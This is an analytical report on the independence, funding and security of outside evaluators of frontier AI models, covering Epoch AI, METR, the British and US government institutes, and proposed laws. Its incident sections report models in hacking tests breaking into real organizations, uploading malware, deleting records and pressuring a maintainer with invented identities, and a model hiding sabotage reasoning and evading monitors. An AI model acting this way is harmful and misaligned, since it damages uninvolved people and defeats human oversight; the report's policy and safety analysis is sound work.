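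Epoch can use the reserved problems to check, though only roughly, whether a model was trained on the others. Suppose a model solves 25% of the problems whose solutions its developer has. If that reflects its real ability, it should solve 12 or 13 of the 50 reserved problems. If its real ability is only 10%, it should solve about 5, and chance would be unlikely to explain the shortfall. But if training on the solutions had raised its score only from 10% to 15%, the expected difference would be two or three problems out of 50, which chance could easily produce.

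Epoch AI still works for OpenAI but now discloses this. Its *Funders* page lists OpenAI's payment for the original FrontierMath benchmark and two further FrontierMath projects in 2026, including an audit of the benchmark's data. Epoch promises to disclose any research sponsorship or data access agreement with industry, although for simplicity it may omit engagements worth less than $30,000. When choosing partners, it considers whether it will have full editorial control over what it publishes. The April test is some evidence that it does, since Epoch published a much lower score for o3 than OpenAI had, even though OpenAI had paid for the benchmark.

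### Free models, donors and governments

Epoch and METR both publish a good deal about their funding, and they have made different choices:

| Source of support | Epoch AI | METR |
|---|---|---|
| Fees from developers | OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic | None |
| Free use of models | Not listed | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon |
| Philanthropy | Mostly Coefficient Giving | Many foundations and individuals |
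| Government | Consulting for the UK and the EU | EU contract and UK support |

Epoch tries to charge developers at least as much as industry consultants would, so that donors' money doesn't subsidize the companies. It spends any profit mainly on its public research. This income makes Epoch less dependent on donors but also gives it a reason to keep its customers happy.

METR avoids that pressure by refusing fees, but using developers' models for free creates a weaker version of it. Barnes, METR's founder, has acknowledged that it is "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives". She noted that several developers give METR free access for research even when it isn't evaluating their models. METR could pay the normal price for the models it uses in research, but it would still need a developer's permission to test an unreleased model.

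METR now refuses all gifts from individual employees of AI companies. Barnes previously wrote that METR was open to these gifts as long as the donors weren't senior decision-makers and the gifts made up less than half of its funding.

Philanthropy can also make an evaluator dependent on a single source. Epoch lists nine grants from Coefficient Giving since 2022, totaling $47.8 million. That is about 96% of the money from donations for which Epoch gives an amount, although the list omits donations under $70,000. Fees from developers reduce this dependence somewhat, so an evaluator that stopped accepting them might have to rely even more on one foundation.

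Some donors have also invested in the companies that evaluators examine. When Anthropic announced its first large funding round in 2021, it named Jaan Tallinn as the lead investor and listed Dustin Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt among the others. Moskovitz is a main donor to Coefficient Giving. Tallinn gave Epoch $600,000 in January 2025, and Schmidt's foundation, Schmidt Sciences, has supported Epoch and METR.

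Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* that funding an evaluator through an investor's charity doesn't remove the conflict of interest, and asks whether people would trust an environmental inspector with similar links to oil companies. Bak-Coleman expects defenders to reply that some of these investors have moved their shares into charitable vehicles. Those investors would no longer profit personally, but their charities would still have more to give away if Anthropic became more valuable.

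Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, expects new AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI go public. Coefficient has already given $36 million to Redwood Research, one of two organizations OpenAI brought in to investigate its agents' attack on Hugging Face. Stan argues that independent scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on how much those companies are worth.

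This probably gives any one evaluator little reason to soften a report, because a single report would hardly change its next grant. The greater risk is that if AI companies lost much of their value, evaluators' budgets could shrink across the field just as the companies were under pressure to cut spending on safety.

Epoch has a more direct stake, because it invests part of its funds in semiconductor and AI shares. It reasons that gains would give it more money when its work matters most. This is a sensible way to manage its finances, but under Anthropic's rule for evaluators, Epoch could not own shares in any developer it evaluates.

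Donors' beliefs may bias evaluators the other way. Many people who give money to AI safety do so because they think AI is dangerous, and an evaluator that wanted to please them might exaggerate the danger. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports attacks on some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long treated AI as a serious threat. Because the two criticisms concern opposite errors, an evaluator can't answer both by becoming harsher or more lenient. It would have to show readers enough evidence to judge the findings for themselves.

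Government money could make evaluators less dependent on companies and donors. METR, for example, gets a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office. But officials can apply pressure too. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), staff at the US government's testing centre have been reporting informally to a White House office.

### What disclosure rules leave out

Staff may also have ties to developers that no funding rule covers. In the NPR story *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Huo (2026) found many questions about the field's independence as Anthropic and OpenAI expanded their work with outside evaluators. In December 2025, the AI Evaluator Forum published a standard, AEF-1, with a checklist that evaluators can use to disclose conflicts of interest, including whether anyone working on an evaluation also works for the developer or a direct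 competitor.

Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, objects that this question misses people who have recently left a developer, have finished consulting for one or are waiting for a job offer. Medical and scientific journals usually look further back. The journal *PNAS*, for example, asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months. Bak-Coleman gives three examples of what the checklist misses:

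- A researcher left OpenAI for METR and then worked on a METR report that covered OpenAI. The report's checklist did not mention the earlier job.
- A researcher who had advised OpenAI on the risks of AI persuasion, and contributed to its safety report on GPT-4o, later co-wrote a Transluce evaluation of that model.
- A member of METR's team discussed a job with Anthropic during the November assessment. METR correctly answered "no" to the question about simultaneous employment.

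The checklist did not cover the third case, a conflict that METR disclosed elsewhere in its report because it thought readers should know about it. Adding questions about recent work and job offers would take little effort. Banning everyone with such a history would exclude many experienced evaluators, because few people outside AI companies have built or tested frontier models.

AEF-1 also prohibits the developer being evaluated from controlling the evaluator, but this rule doesn't extend to the developer's competitors. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and OpenAI chose Goodfire as one of its embedded assessors in November 2026. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that no public evidence shows that Anthropic controls Goodfire, and AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake if Anthropic still holds it. But a competitor's money can also bias a result, as Oostrom's study of drug trials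 suggested. The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology let guideline panel members with ties to a competing company discuss the affected recommendations but not vote on them.

Bak-Coleman's examples show that these ties exist, but not that they changed any finding. The ties in the drug trials were also much closer than a grant from a charity whose donor owns shares. But under METR's conflict-of-interest policy, a tie can be a problem without proof of bias. The test is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would have "materially less trust in the assessment". Some of the ties Bak-Coleman describes would probably fail that test even if the evaluators had done their work perfectly.

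### A pooled assessment fund

Koivula and Tlaie propose that AI companies pay into a common AI Assessment Fund, which would choose and pay the evaluators. They base the proposal on Germany's TÜV inspection associations. After a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 business owners set up an association to inspect and insure boilers, and it grew into a system that now also covers cars and medical devices.

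Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. Koivula and Tlaie put that spending at $19–100 billion for the largest companies, so each of them would contribute roughly $10–50 million. That is similar to what large American companies pay their financial auditors, but much less than the average of $200 million a year that Anthropic expects to spend under the Accenture agreement. Capital spending may be the wrong basis for the fee. A developer that rents most of its computers from a cloud company has little capital spending, so it could pay very little while training some of the most capable models.

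An independent nonprofit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. The nonprofit would set minimum qualifications for evaluators, approve evaluation methods and move evaluators to a different company after a set period. Evaluators would have a protected way to report interference, and companies that retaliated would face penalties. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, would recruit the first members and provide the initial funding.

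The main advantage of a central fund is that a developer could no longer punish an evaluator by withholding its fee or reward it with another contract. The reform that made Gujarat's auditors more accurate included both central payment and random assignment. Koivula and Tlaie would have the fund select the evaluators but don't specify that it should do so randomly. Random selection from a qualified list would make it harder for a developer to lobby for a lenient evaluator.

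A company could still put pressure on the fund. Suppose the largest of five contributors provides $50 million of a $150 million budget. If contributions are voluntary, that company can threaten to withdraw a third of the budget. This is a weaker threat than ending an evaluator's only contract, but it could affect every evaluator at once. A reserve covering several years of work would help the fund withstand a withdrawal, and a legal duty to pay would remove the threat.

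Pooling also doesn't remove interests that the companies share. Although they compete, they might all prefer cheap tests, narrow definitions of danger and long delays before publication. They could pursue these aims through the fund's rules without interfering in a particular evaluation. For instance, if the fund accepted only evaluators with a record of testing frontier models, it would favour organizations that developers had already chosen to give access to their models. If the industry's own forum provided the first money and convened the founders, the companies would have influence when the fund wrote these rules.

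A pool would also not remove every commercial tie between evaluators and AI companies. If the fund hired Accenture to examine Anthropic, Accenture would still earn money from clients who used Claude. The fund would need separate rules on evaluators' other business, shareholdings and future jobs, and Koivula and Tlaie recognize all three as problems. Anthropic would also still decide what the evaluators could see, unless membership in the fund required companies to grant access.

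The history of credit ratings suggests that a pool may be hard to set up. In 2010, the US Senate voted to create a board that would assign rating agencies to certain complex investments, so that issuers could no longer choose their own. The final law required the Securities and Exchange Commission to study the idea first, and the commission never created the board.

A more recent proposal, the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), would give the government a larger role. A federal clearinghouse, supported by fees from developers who opted in, would accredit auditors, assign them to developers and oversee their work. But the developers with the most to hide would have the most reason to stay out, unless customers, insurers or regulators insisted on an audit. The proposal favours private auditors partly because recent Supreme Court decisions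 have left federal agencies more open to partisan influence. The clearinghouse would be exposed to the same influence, and a government that wanted a lenient result could get one by choosing which auditors to accredit.

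## Government institutes as evaluators

Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation test frontier models at public expense, so no AI company can punish them by withholding a fee. They can also draw on sensitive government information about likely attackers. But before release they can usually test only the models that companies choose to share, and both answer to politicians who can change their mission.

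### Legal basis and funding

The AI Security Institute is a directorate of Britain's science ministry, not a regulator, and it relies on companies' goodwill for access to their models. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that the institute has no legal power to make companies share their models, and that Parliament would have to pass a law to give it that power.

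The American centre belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Commerce Department's standards agency, and also works through voluntary agreements. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that led to a voluntary framework for government testing. Under it, companies can submit a model up to 30 days before release (Goryachev, *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary*, 2026). The tests concern hacking (Stanciuc, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, 2026). The White House finished the framework in August but hasn't published it (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026), so outsiders can't judge how demanding the tests are. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects to accepting AI on "institutional faith rather than verifiable evidence".

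Britain gave the taskforce that became its institute £100 million in 2023, while Congress set aside up to $10 million for the American institute in 2024. Because this money is public, neither institute depends on fees from developers, but governments can cut it, as NASA's software checkers found. The institutes also pay less than AI companies do, although Cavanaugh and Camilleri say the British one has still recruited top technical people.

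Public funding does not make every test independent of industry. In October 2026 Scale AI, a partner of the American centre, published a chemistry benchmark meant to help government agencies judge the risks of AI models, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Scale sells data to AI developers, and Meta bought 49% of the company in 2025.

### How the British institute tests a model

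The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written in the institute's first year or so, describes three levels of testing. The institute called this testing system a work in progress.

The first level is automated and takes a few days, or one to two weeks including quality checks and a report. The model answers questions about dangerous subjects, and another AI model grades the answers using marking schemes written by experts. The institute checks this grading against scores from human experts. It also tests hacking skills by giving the model software tools and asking it to find text hidden in a computer system, a task that is easy to score.

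If the results are worrying or surprising, the institute moves to the second level, which takes another one to two weeks. Staff tailor the elicitation to the model and devise new attacks on its safeguards. The third level takes several weeks. Specialists may spend long sessions trying to get the model's help with a harmful project, or the institute may run a trial comparing people who use the model with people who have only existing tools, such as internet search.

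This saves time, but a dangerous model that the first level misses never reaches the later ones. If, hypothetically, the first level flagged 60% of dangerous models and the later levels caught 90% of those, the institute would find only 54%. The institute described the first level as having low accuracy, and said it didn't yet know how well the quick tests predicted the results of the slow ones. It had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which by its own timetable is enough for little more than the first level.

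The institute said the science was too immature for its evaluations to certify a model as safe, so a company that advertises a government test as a seal of approval would be claiming more than the testers do.

### What happens when they find a problem

Usually the institute or the centre tells the developer what it finds, and the developer decides what to do. In 2025 the American centre found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker who combined them with a trick that hijacked the AI agent could take control of the agent's computer in about half of attempts. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025) says the company fixed the flaws within one business day. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the British institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in tests before release.

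Developers have good reason to fix flaws like these, which are easy to repair and would embarrass them if attackers found them first. It is less clear what a company would do about a finding it couldn't fix without delaying a product.

The British evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in 2026 was closer to that case. The institute looked at whether the model would sabotage work and whether a monitor would notice. Monitors that saw only the model's actions were significantly less reliable than monitors that also read its reasoning. Callahan (2026), in *GPT-5.6 Can Game Its Safety Evaluations. The Government Cleared It Anyway*, an article that appears to be AI-written, summarizes the results. In 76% of the cases where the model carried on with sabotage, it reasoned about the sabotage without disclosing it. It also took more sophisticated steps than GPT-5.5 to avoid monitoring.

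The 76% is a share of the cases in which the model was already engaged in sabotage, so it doesn't measure how often the model would start. But it does show that a company could miss a lot by watching only what the model does. OpenAI released the model on 9 July and said it had found no evidence of a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than in the models it used for comparison. The institute could not have stopped the release if it had disagreed.

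The US government can act more forcefully, though not through its testing centre. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), the Commerce Department used export controls in June to order Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 model, days after its release, citing national security. The following month CNBC reported, in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), that officials were deciding which companies and agencies could use the newest models, but a White House official told CNBC that the White House did not approve private companies' releases. Without published criteria, it is hard to know how much test results influence these decisions, or whether a company could predict what would lead to one.

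### The American evaluation of DeepSeek

The centre's best-known public evaluation, *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models* (2025), compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American models on 19 benchmarks. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so the centre could test them without asking permission.

The best American model solved over 20% more of the software engineering and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model. The differences in security were much larger. When the centre used a common technique for getting past safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. The centre also planted malicious instructions in material that AI agents would read while doing a task. Agents built on the DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely to follow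 them as agents built on the American models.

The centre also measured how often the models repeated what it considered misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives. DeepSeek's models did so four times as often as the American ones. Trump's AI Action Plan had required the centre to examine Chinese models for such narratives. The result may well be right, but a test covering only one government's propaganda can't show which models are more politically biased overall. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department runs the centre, said the evaluation showed that "American AI dominates".

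So politicians influenced what the centre measured and how the public heard about it, but there is less reason to think they influenced the results. A gap of 94% to 8% is too large to come from a few generous grading decisions, and other researchers can test the same models because their weights are public.

Britain's AI Security Institute, part of a government with a different political position, recently provided a partial check on the American findings. It compared the hacking abilities of open models, whose weights anyone can download, with those of closed ones. It found that DeepSeek V4-Pro and GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, performed about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. This supports the American finding that the Chinese models were behind, but suggests that the lead is short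 and shrinking. The British evaluation covered newer models and tested only hacking, so it can't confirm the American findings on safeguards or propaganda.

### Evidence of political influence

The British and US institutes both originally had "Safety" in their names. Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, and the government said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. In June 2025 Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". By October the British institute was calling its US partner the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026).

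Renaming an institute does not necessarily change its work. The British institute continued to study how AI persuades people, a subject it had earlier listed under "societal impacts", and published a large study of it in *Science*. The American centre's mission, however, changed along with its name. Lutnick's announcement gave the centre the job of guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. An evaluator with that job has a reason to avoid findings that foreign regulators could use against American companies. The centre's staff have also been reporting informally to a White House office, as the previous section noted.

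Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the British institute to also help build a domestic industry of AI evaluators, which the government thinks could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030. The institute already supplies Inspect, free evaluation software that several other national institutes and private evaluators use. Sharing the software lowers costs but also spreads any errors in it. If the institute were responsible for the industry's growth, it might hesitate to criticize poor work by British evaluators.

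The most direct interference with the British institute so far came from the US government. On 22 September 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies not to share the models with the institute until American officials had tested them. A senior official explained that "they're American companies". *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) adds that the White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure first.

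That is a reasonable concern about a model that is good at hacking, but the order of testing matters when time is short. If American officials tested first and used all 30 days their framework allows, British testers would not receive the model until the day of its release.

The US administration dropped the request after 17 days. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) describes the reversal as a sign of a softer attitude to international safety work. The British institute had lost its access through no fault of its own and could do little to regain it. Public funding protected the institute from the companies, but the US government could still disrupt its access to their models because the companies are based in the US.

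None of these episodes shows a politician changing a test result. The American centre reported flaws in an American company's product, and the British institute reported unwelcome findings about OpenAI's best model while depending on OpenAI for access. The evidence points to influence over what the two bodies study, and over which models they get and when. But outsiders would more easily notice a change of name or a blocked test than pressure to soften an unpublished report, so the lack of known cases isn't strong evidence that there have been none.

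### Who lets evaluators in

When testing is voluntary, companies with something to hide can decline it. Suppose that 60% of new models go through outside testing, and that 5% of the tested models are dangerous but 20% of the untested ones are. Someone who assumed that the tested models were typical would estimate that 5% of all new models are dangerous, when the true figure is 11%. Testing the same models better would not correct this error.

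The Future of Life Institute's index, published in July 2026, roughly shows which companies allow outside scrutiny. A panel of seven experts graded nine companies using evidence collected up to 3 June. Three of the six indicators in its "risk assessment" category cover whether outsiders review the company's own evaluations, whether outsiders test models before release, and whether the company pays people who report flaws.

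| Company | Risk assessment grade | Answered the index's survey |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | Yes |
| xAI | D− | No |
| Z.ai | F | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | F | No |
| DeepSeek | F | No |
| Mistral | F | No |

The panel ranked OpenAI first in this category, partly because it worked with a variety of outside testers. The companies that evaluators know best got the highest grades, and the four that didn't answer the survey are all near the bottom. This fits the worry about voluntary testing. But the grades combine outside testing with the quality of a company's own tests, so a low grade could come from either. The survey asked about outside testing, so companies that didn't answer it may also have received lower grades because the panel had less evidence.

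The index's publisher, the Future of Life Institute, isn't neutral. It campaigns for stricter limits on AI and organized a 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause. The index gives companies credit for answering its survey and for endorsing an October 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute also organized, but these two indicators are in a separate category and don't count towards the grades in the table. The panel members set the grades, but the institute chose the panel and the indicators.

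Open models reduce the problem of coverage because governments can test them without an invitation, as the American centre and the British institute both did with Chinese models. However, governments usually have to wait for the release, and by then nobody can recall the downloaded copies. Closed models from unwilling companies, and models that a company uses only internally, remain out of reach.

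### What laws and pledges require

Governments have begun to ask for outside evaluation, but they mean different things by it. This was the position in early December 2026, leaving aside state laws such as the one that will require audits in Illinois:

| Measure | Outside evaluation | Test of independence | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The European Commission can evaluate models or appoint experts to do it | Experts must be independent of every AI provider | In force; the Commission gained these powers in August 2026 |
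| EU code of practice | Companies bring in outside evaluators, with exceptions | Evaluators must be external and independent; the listed qualifications cover skill, security and confidentiality | Voluntary |
| White House accord | An outside auditor or evaluator checks the company's controls | "Independent" and external, with no further test reported | Signed 29 September 2026; voluntary |
| FRONTIER Act | Licensed organizations check companies' safety frameworks | Outside the AI companies and not run by the industry | Bill, since revised |
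| MONITOR Act | Government approval before release | A government regulator decides | Bill |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators work inside companies | Evaluators come from the government | Discussion draft |

The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate and adversarially test them, but lets the developers do this themselves. The code of practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply, also requires outside evaluators unless the model is about as safe as one already assessed or the company can't find anyone qualified after an early search. The code suggests advertising for 20 working days. If the search fails, the company still decides whether the risk is acceptable, but must take the extra uncertainty into account. When the code opened for signature in 2025, Meta refused to sign and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security.

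The Commission has stronger powers. It can demand access to a model, including its source code, and fine a company that refuses. Its experts must be independent of *every* AI provider, including the developer's competitors, whereas the AI Evaluator Forum's standard mostly just requires evaluators to disclose ties to competitors. The Commission's rule might exclude many experienced evaluators if applied strictly. The Act doesn't specify, for example, whether METR's free use of developers' models counts as dependence.

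The White House accord covers six American companies: Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. Each company should have controls on its models, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator that also checks them, and an independent board committee that receives all the reports. Large companies manage financial risk in a similar way. The accord would extend outside checks to xAI and Meta, which had low grades in the index, but not to Mistral or the Chinese companies.

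The outside auditor judges whether the company's controls work, which is a narrower task than judging whether its model is dangerous. The reports go to the board, and the four layers don't include publication. Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls the arrangement for independent assessments a "giant loophole" and asks who will audit the auditors. Desai's company sells accredited AI assessments, so it would gain from a rule limiting this work to accredited firms. But the question is fair, since a company could meet the accord's terms by choosing a lenient auditor.

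The proposals in Congress would go further. Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*, support the FRONTIER Act because it would create a market for independent verification, which they hope would attract engineers, auditors and eventually insurers. They argue that the public learned of that summer's hacking incidents only because the companies chose to disclose them. A licence would set a minimum standard, but lenient verifiers could still win business if developers could choose their own, as in Gujarat.

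Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares the three proposals as they stood on 4 December. The revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so an evaluator might have little to judge a company against except the company's own safety framework. Under the MONITOR Act, a company would need approval before releasing an advanced model. A company that refused testing would not get approval, which would largely solve the problem of coverage for models released in the United States. The SAFE AI Act, which has one Republican backer, would reach models earlier by placing government evaluators inside the companies, somewhat like METR's team at Anthropic but backed by law. Most of its measures would not start for 18 months.

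All three would place the new regulator in the Commerce Department, which already houses the American testing centre. The regulator would have legal powers that the centre lacks, including the power to block dangerous models. But it would report to the department whose secretary told the centre to protect American companies from foreign rules.

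## Security risks and other costs of outside testing

Most of these laws and pledges would let more outsiders handle powerful models, often before release. In the summer of 2026, several companies and the British institute discovered that such testing can do harm, when models that outside evaluators were testing attacked people and organizations unconnected to the tests. Meanwhile, METR disclosed that hackers had attacked its systems.

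### Claude models in Irregular's test environment

Irregular, a security-testing company, builds simulated computer networks for several AI developers' hacking tests and helps run the tests. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic then searched its own records and, on 30 July, published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), which describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems.

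In all three cases, Anthropic told the model in its prompt that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but Irregular's environment was connected. Neither company knew this, and Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding between them.

Claude Opus 4.7 did the most serious damage. It attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target, obtained credentials, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public code library, and 15 outside systems installed it within about an hour. One belonged to a security company, whose database the model then entered. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it identified the target as real.

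Anthropic began its review on 23 July, stopped all its hacking tests that day, and notified the affected organizations four days later. The two it managed to reach had not noticed anything, although the earliest of the three incidents dated from April. In August Anthropic found a fourth incident, which had gone unnoticed since January.

Meta and OpenAI also reported break-ins by their models during Irregular's tests. Risky Bulletin's *Meta's AI joins Anthropic and OpenAI in the hacky-hacky* reports that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 broke into an unnamed company.

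In July, Anthropic called its incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment. It revised that view in September, after rerunning the models from various points in the records with altered evidence. It now thinks the models were reckless and interpreted the evidence in ways that let them continue. Mythos 5 kept attacking when the researchers made it clearer that the environment was real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model may have stopped by luck, since it continued the attack in most of the reruns.

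Anthropic acknowledged that it should not have made such strong claims about what its models believed based only on what they had written. Its first explanation was also more flattering to the models than the corrected one, and an outside reviewer might have challenged it sooner. But Anthropic corrected the explanation itself, when METR was about to start an eight-week investigation.

### The British institute's test

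The AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar problem with a test it ran itself. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, it gave seven models a hacking challenge and ran 122 attempts in all. In 10 of these, a model took unauthorized action against real people or organizations. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unauthorized actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to pressure the person who had to approve it. That person refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but said that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it. The actions began on 25 July. AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and stopped every run within an hour of the alert.

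The two cases differed in who controlled each safeguard:

| Safeguard | Anthropic's tests with Irregular | AISI's test |
|---|---|---|
| Internet connection | Irregular's environment left it open by mistake | AISI opened it deliberately |
| Filters against misuse | Anthropic left them off | AISI switched them off, with the developers' permission |
| Instructions | Anthropic told the model it had no internet access but did not say which systems were off limits | AISI did not tell the model to avoid deceiving people or acting over the internet |
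| Monitoring | Both companies could have reviewed the runs more thoroughly | AISI had only general security monitoring |

Mythos 5 took unauthorized action in 9 of its 43 runs at AISI (about one in five). Irregular says that incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations. The rates aren't directly comparable, because AISI deliberately gave the models internet access and some of its prompts wrongly led the model to believe that it could not solve the challenge within the rules. But AISI's figure suggests that Irregular's low rate is weak evidence of how a model will behave when it has the opportunity and a reason to break the rules.

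### Whether divided responsibility was to blame

Dividing the work between two companies contributed to the Anthropic incidents. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, but the machines, which Irregular ran, did have it. Either company could have checked this, but neither did. Anthropic had spent much of the spring improving its security and monitoring, but its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) admits that this work had missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all".

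The companies still describe the instructions differently. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says that the model in one scenario received the internal addresses where it would find its target. Anthropic says that none of the prompts specified which systems were in scope. Both can be true, because telling a model where to find its target doesn't forbid it to look elsewhere.

AISI controlled the connection, the instructions and the monitoring in its own test, and still failed to contain the models. The attack on Hugging Face came from OpenAI's own testing. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on 27 June, but the on-call staff decided to let the evaluation continue. OpenAI's agents also got into other outside systems, including those of a customer of Modal Labs, a cloud company.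 Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know at the time that its agents were attacking Hugging Face.

Anthropic found configuration mistakes in its internal tests too, and its models had used some of them, though without compromising any outside system. METR's first scan of its own evaluations found no sign of agents hacking third parties. These cases suggest that outside testing adds one way to make a mistake, but keeping testing inside one organization doesn't prevent mistakes. In both the AISI and Irregular cases, the models were skilled at hacking, had fewer safeguards than usual and could reach the internet, and nobody was watching closely enough to stop them in time.

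Independence may have made more difference to what the public learned. Within about a week, AISI published the number of incidents, the models involved and the time of detection. Irregular gave no total and waited until its customers had made their own statements. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* quotes the computer scientist Alan Woodward as saying that an outside reader could not falsify anything in Irregular's post. Unlike AISI, Irregular depends on AI developers for business, but as a private company it may also have said less because it feared lawsuits.

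### New rules for outside testers

Anthropic now asks everyone who tests its unreleased models with reduced hacking safeguards to follow certain practices, which it says it follows too. By default, tests should have no internet connection, and the evaluator should verify this every time. The evaluator should also confirm that the task has a permitted solution, tell the model exactly what is off limits, and run a live monitor that can end the test. AISI is making similar changes and will require its staff to justify internet access.

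Some of these rules make tests less realistic. Irregular points out that real attackers use the internet, so a test without internet access can underestimate what they could do with a model. The rules also give Anthropic some control over the evaluator's methods. If an evaluator thinks a test needs internet access, Anthropic and the evaluator will decide together whether they can reliably stop a model that oversteps the test's limits.

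A developer's monitoring tools can fail too. When Anthropic tried some of its new monitors on the incident records, those that reviewed a model's reasoning after the fact missed the Mythos 5 case, because that reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. Its live monitors reliably caught the behaviour. An evaluator who borrowed only the after-the-fact monitors would have had the same weakness. The Shuttle committee worried about this problem with shared tools in 1993.

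### Evaluators as targets

Evaluators also have to protect themselves from human attackers. METR (2026) described two attacks on its systems that year. In one, in March, thieves stole a key that gave access to public AI models and used about $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks. A researcher had put the key on a personal server, and faulty AI-written software had left the server open to the public.

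METR did not notice the theft at first because its normal work also uses a lot of computing power. A developer had provided the credits for free, so there was no bill to reveal the theft and no spending limit to stop it. Free model use therefore created a security problem in addition to the conflict of interest that critics had pointed out.

In May, attackers who seemed to want money, and possibly access to frontier models, searched METR's public systems for weaknesses. During the same period, METR had accidentally made unpublished evaluation data accessible, including some from sensitive models. An independent security researcher found the flaw and reported it. The attackers had tried the same entry point, but METR found no evidence that they had discovered the flaw or seen any private data.

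METR called both incidents near misses. It believes nobody accessed sensitive information in either, and it has since hired a head of security and separated its public systems from its internal ones. But an organization of its size can't easily match a developer's defences. In 2026 Anthropic temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, which is more than five times the size of METR's whole technical staff.

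The risk of losing a secret grows with the number of organizations that hold it. Suppose that each organization has a 2% chance of losing the secret in a given year, and that these risks are unrelated. If only the developer holds it, the risk is 2%. If four evaluators hold it as well, the chance that at least one of the five loses it is 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6%. A single break-in at METR could also expose secrets from four developers, because it has worked with internal models from all of them.

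In practice, evaluators don't all hold the same secrets. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, try to match the protection to what each evaluator can reach. The Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, published their study with support from Google. They drew on workshops and consultations with 39 experts, including people from AI companies, and rated the risks of different kinds of access. These are some of their ratings:

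| What the evaluator can do | Theft of the model | Tampering with the model | Accidental exposure | Stolen credentials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send inputs and read outputs | Medium | – | Low | Medium |
| Read the model's internals | High | – | High | Medium |
| Change the model's internals | Medium | High | Medium | Medium |
| See evaluation data and results | – | Low | High | Medium |

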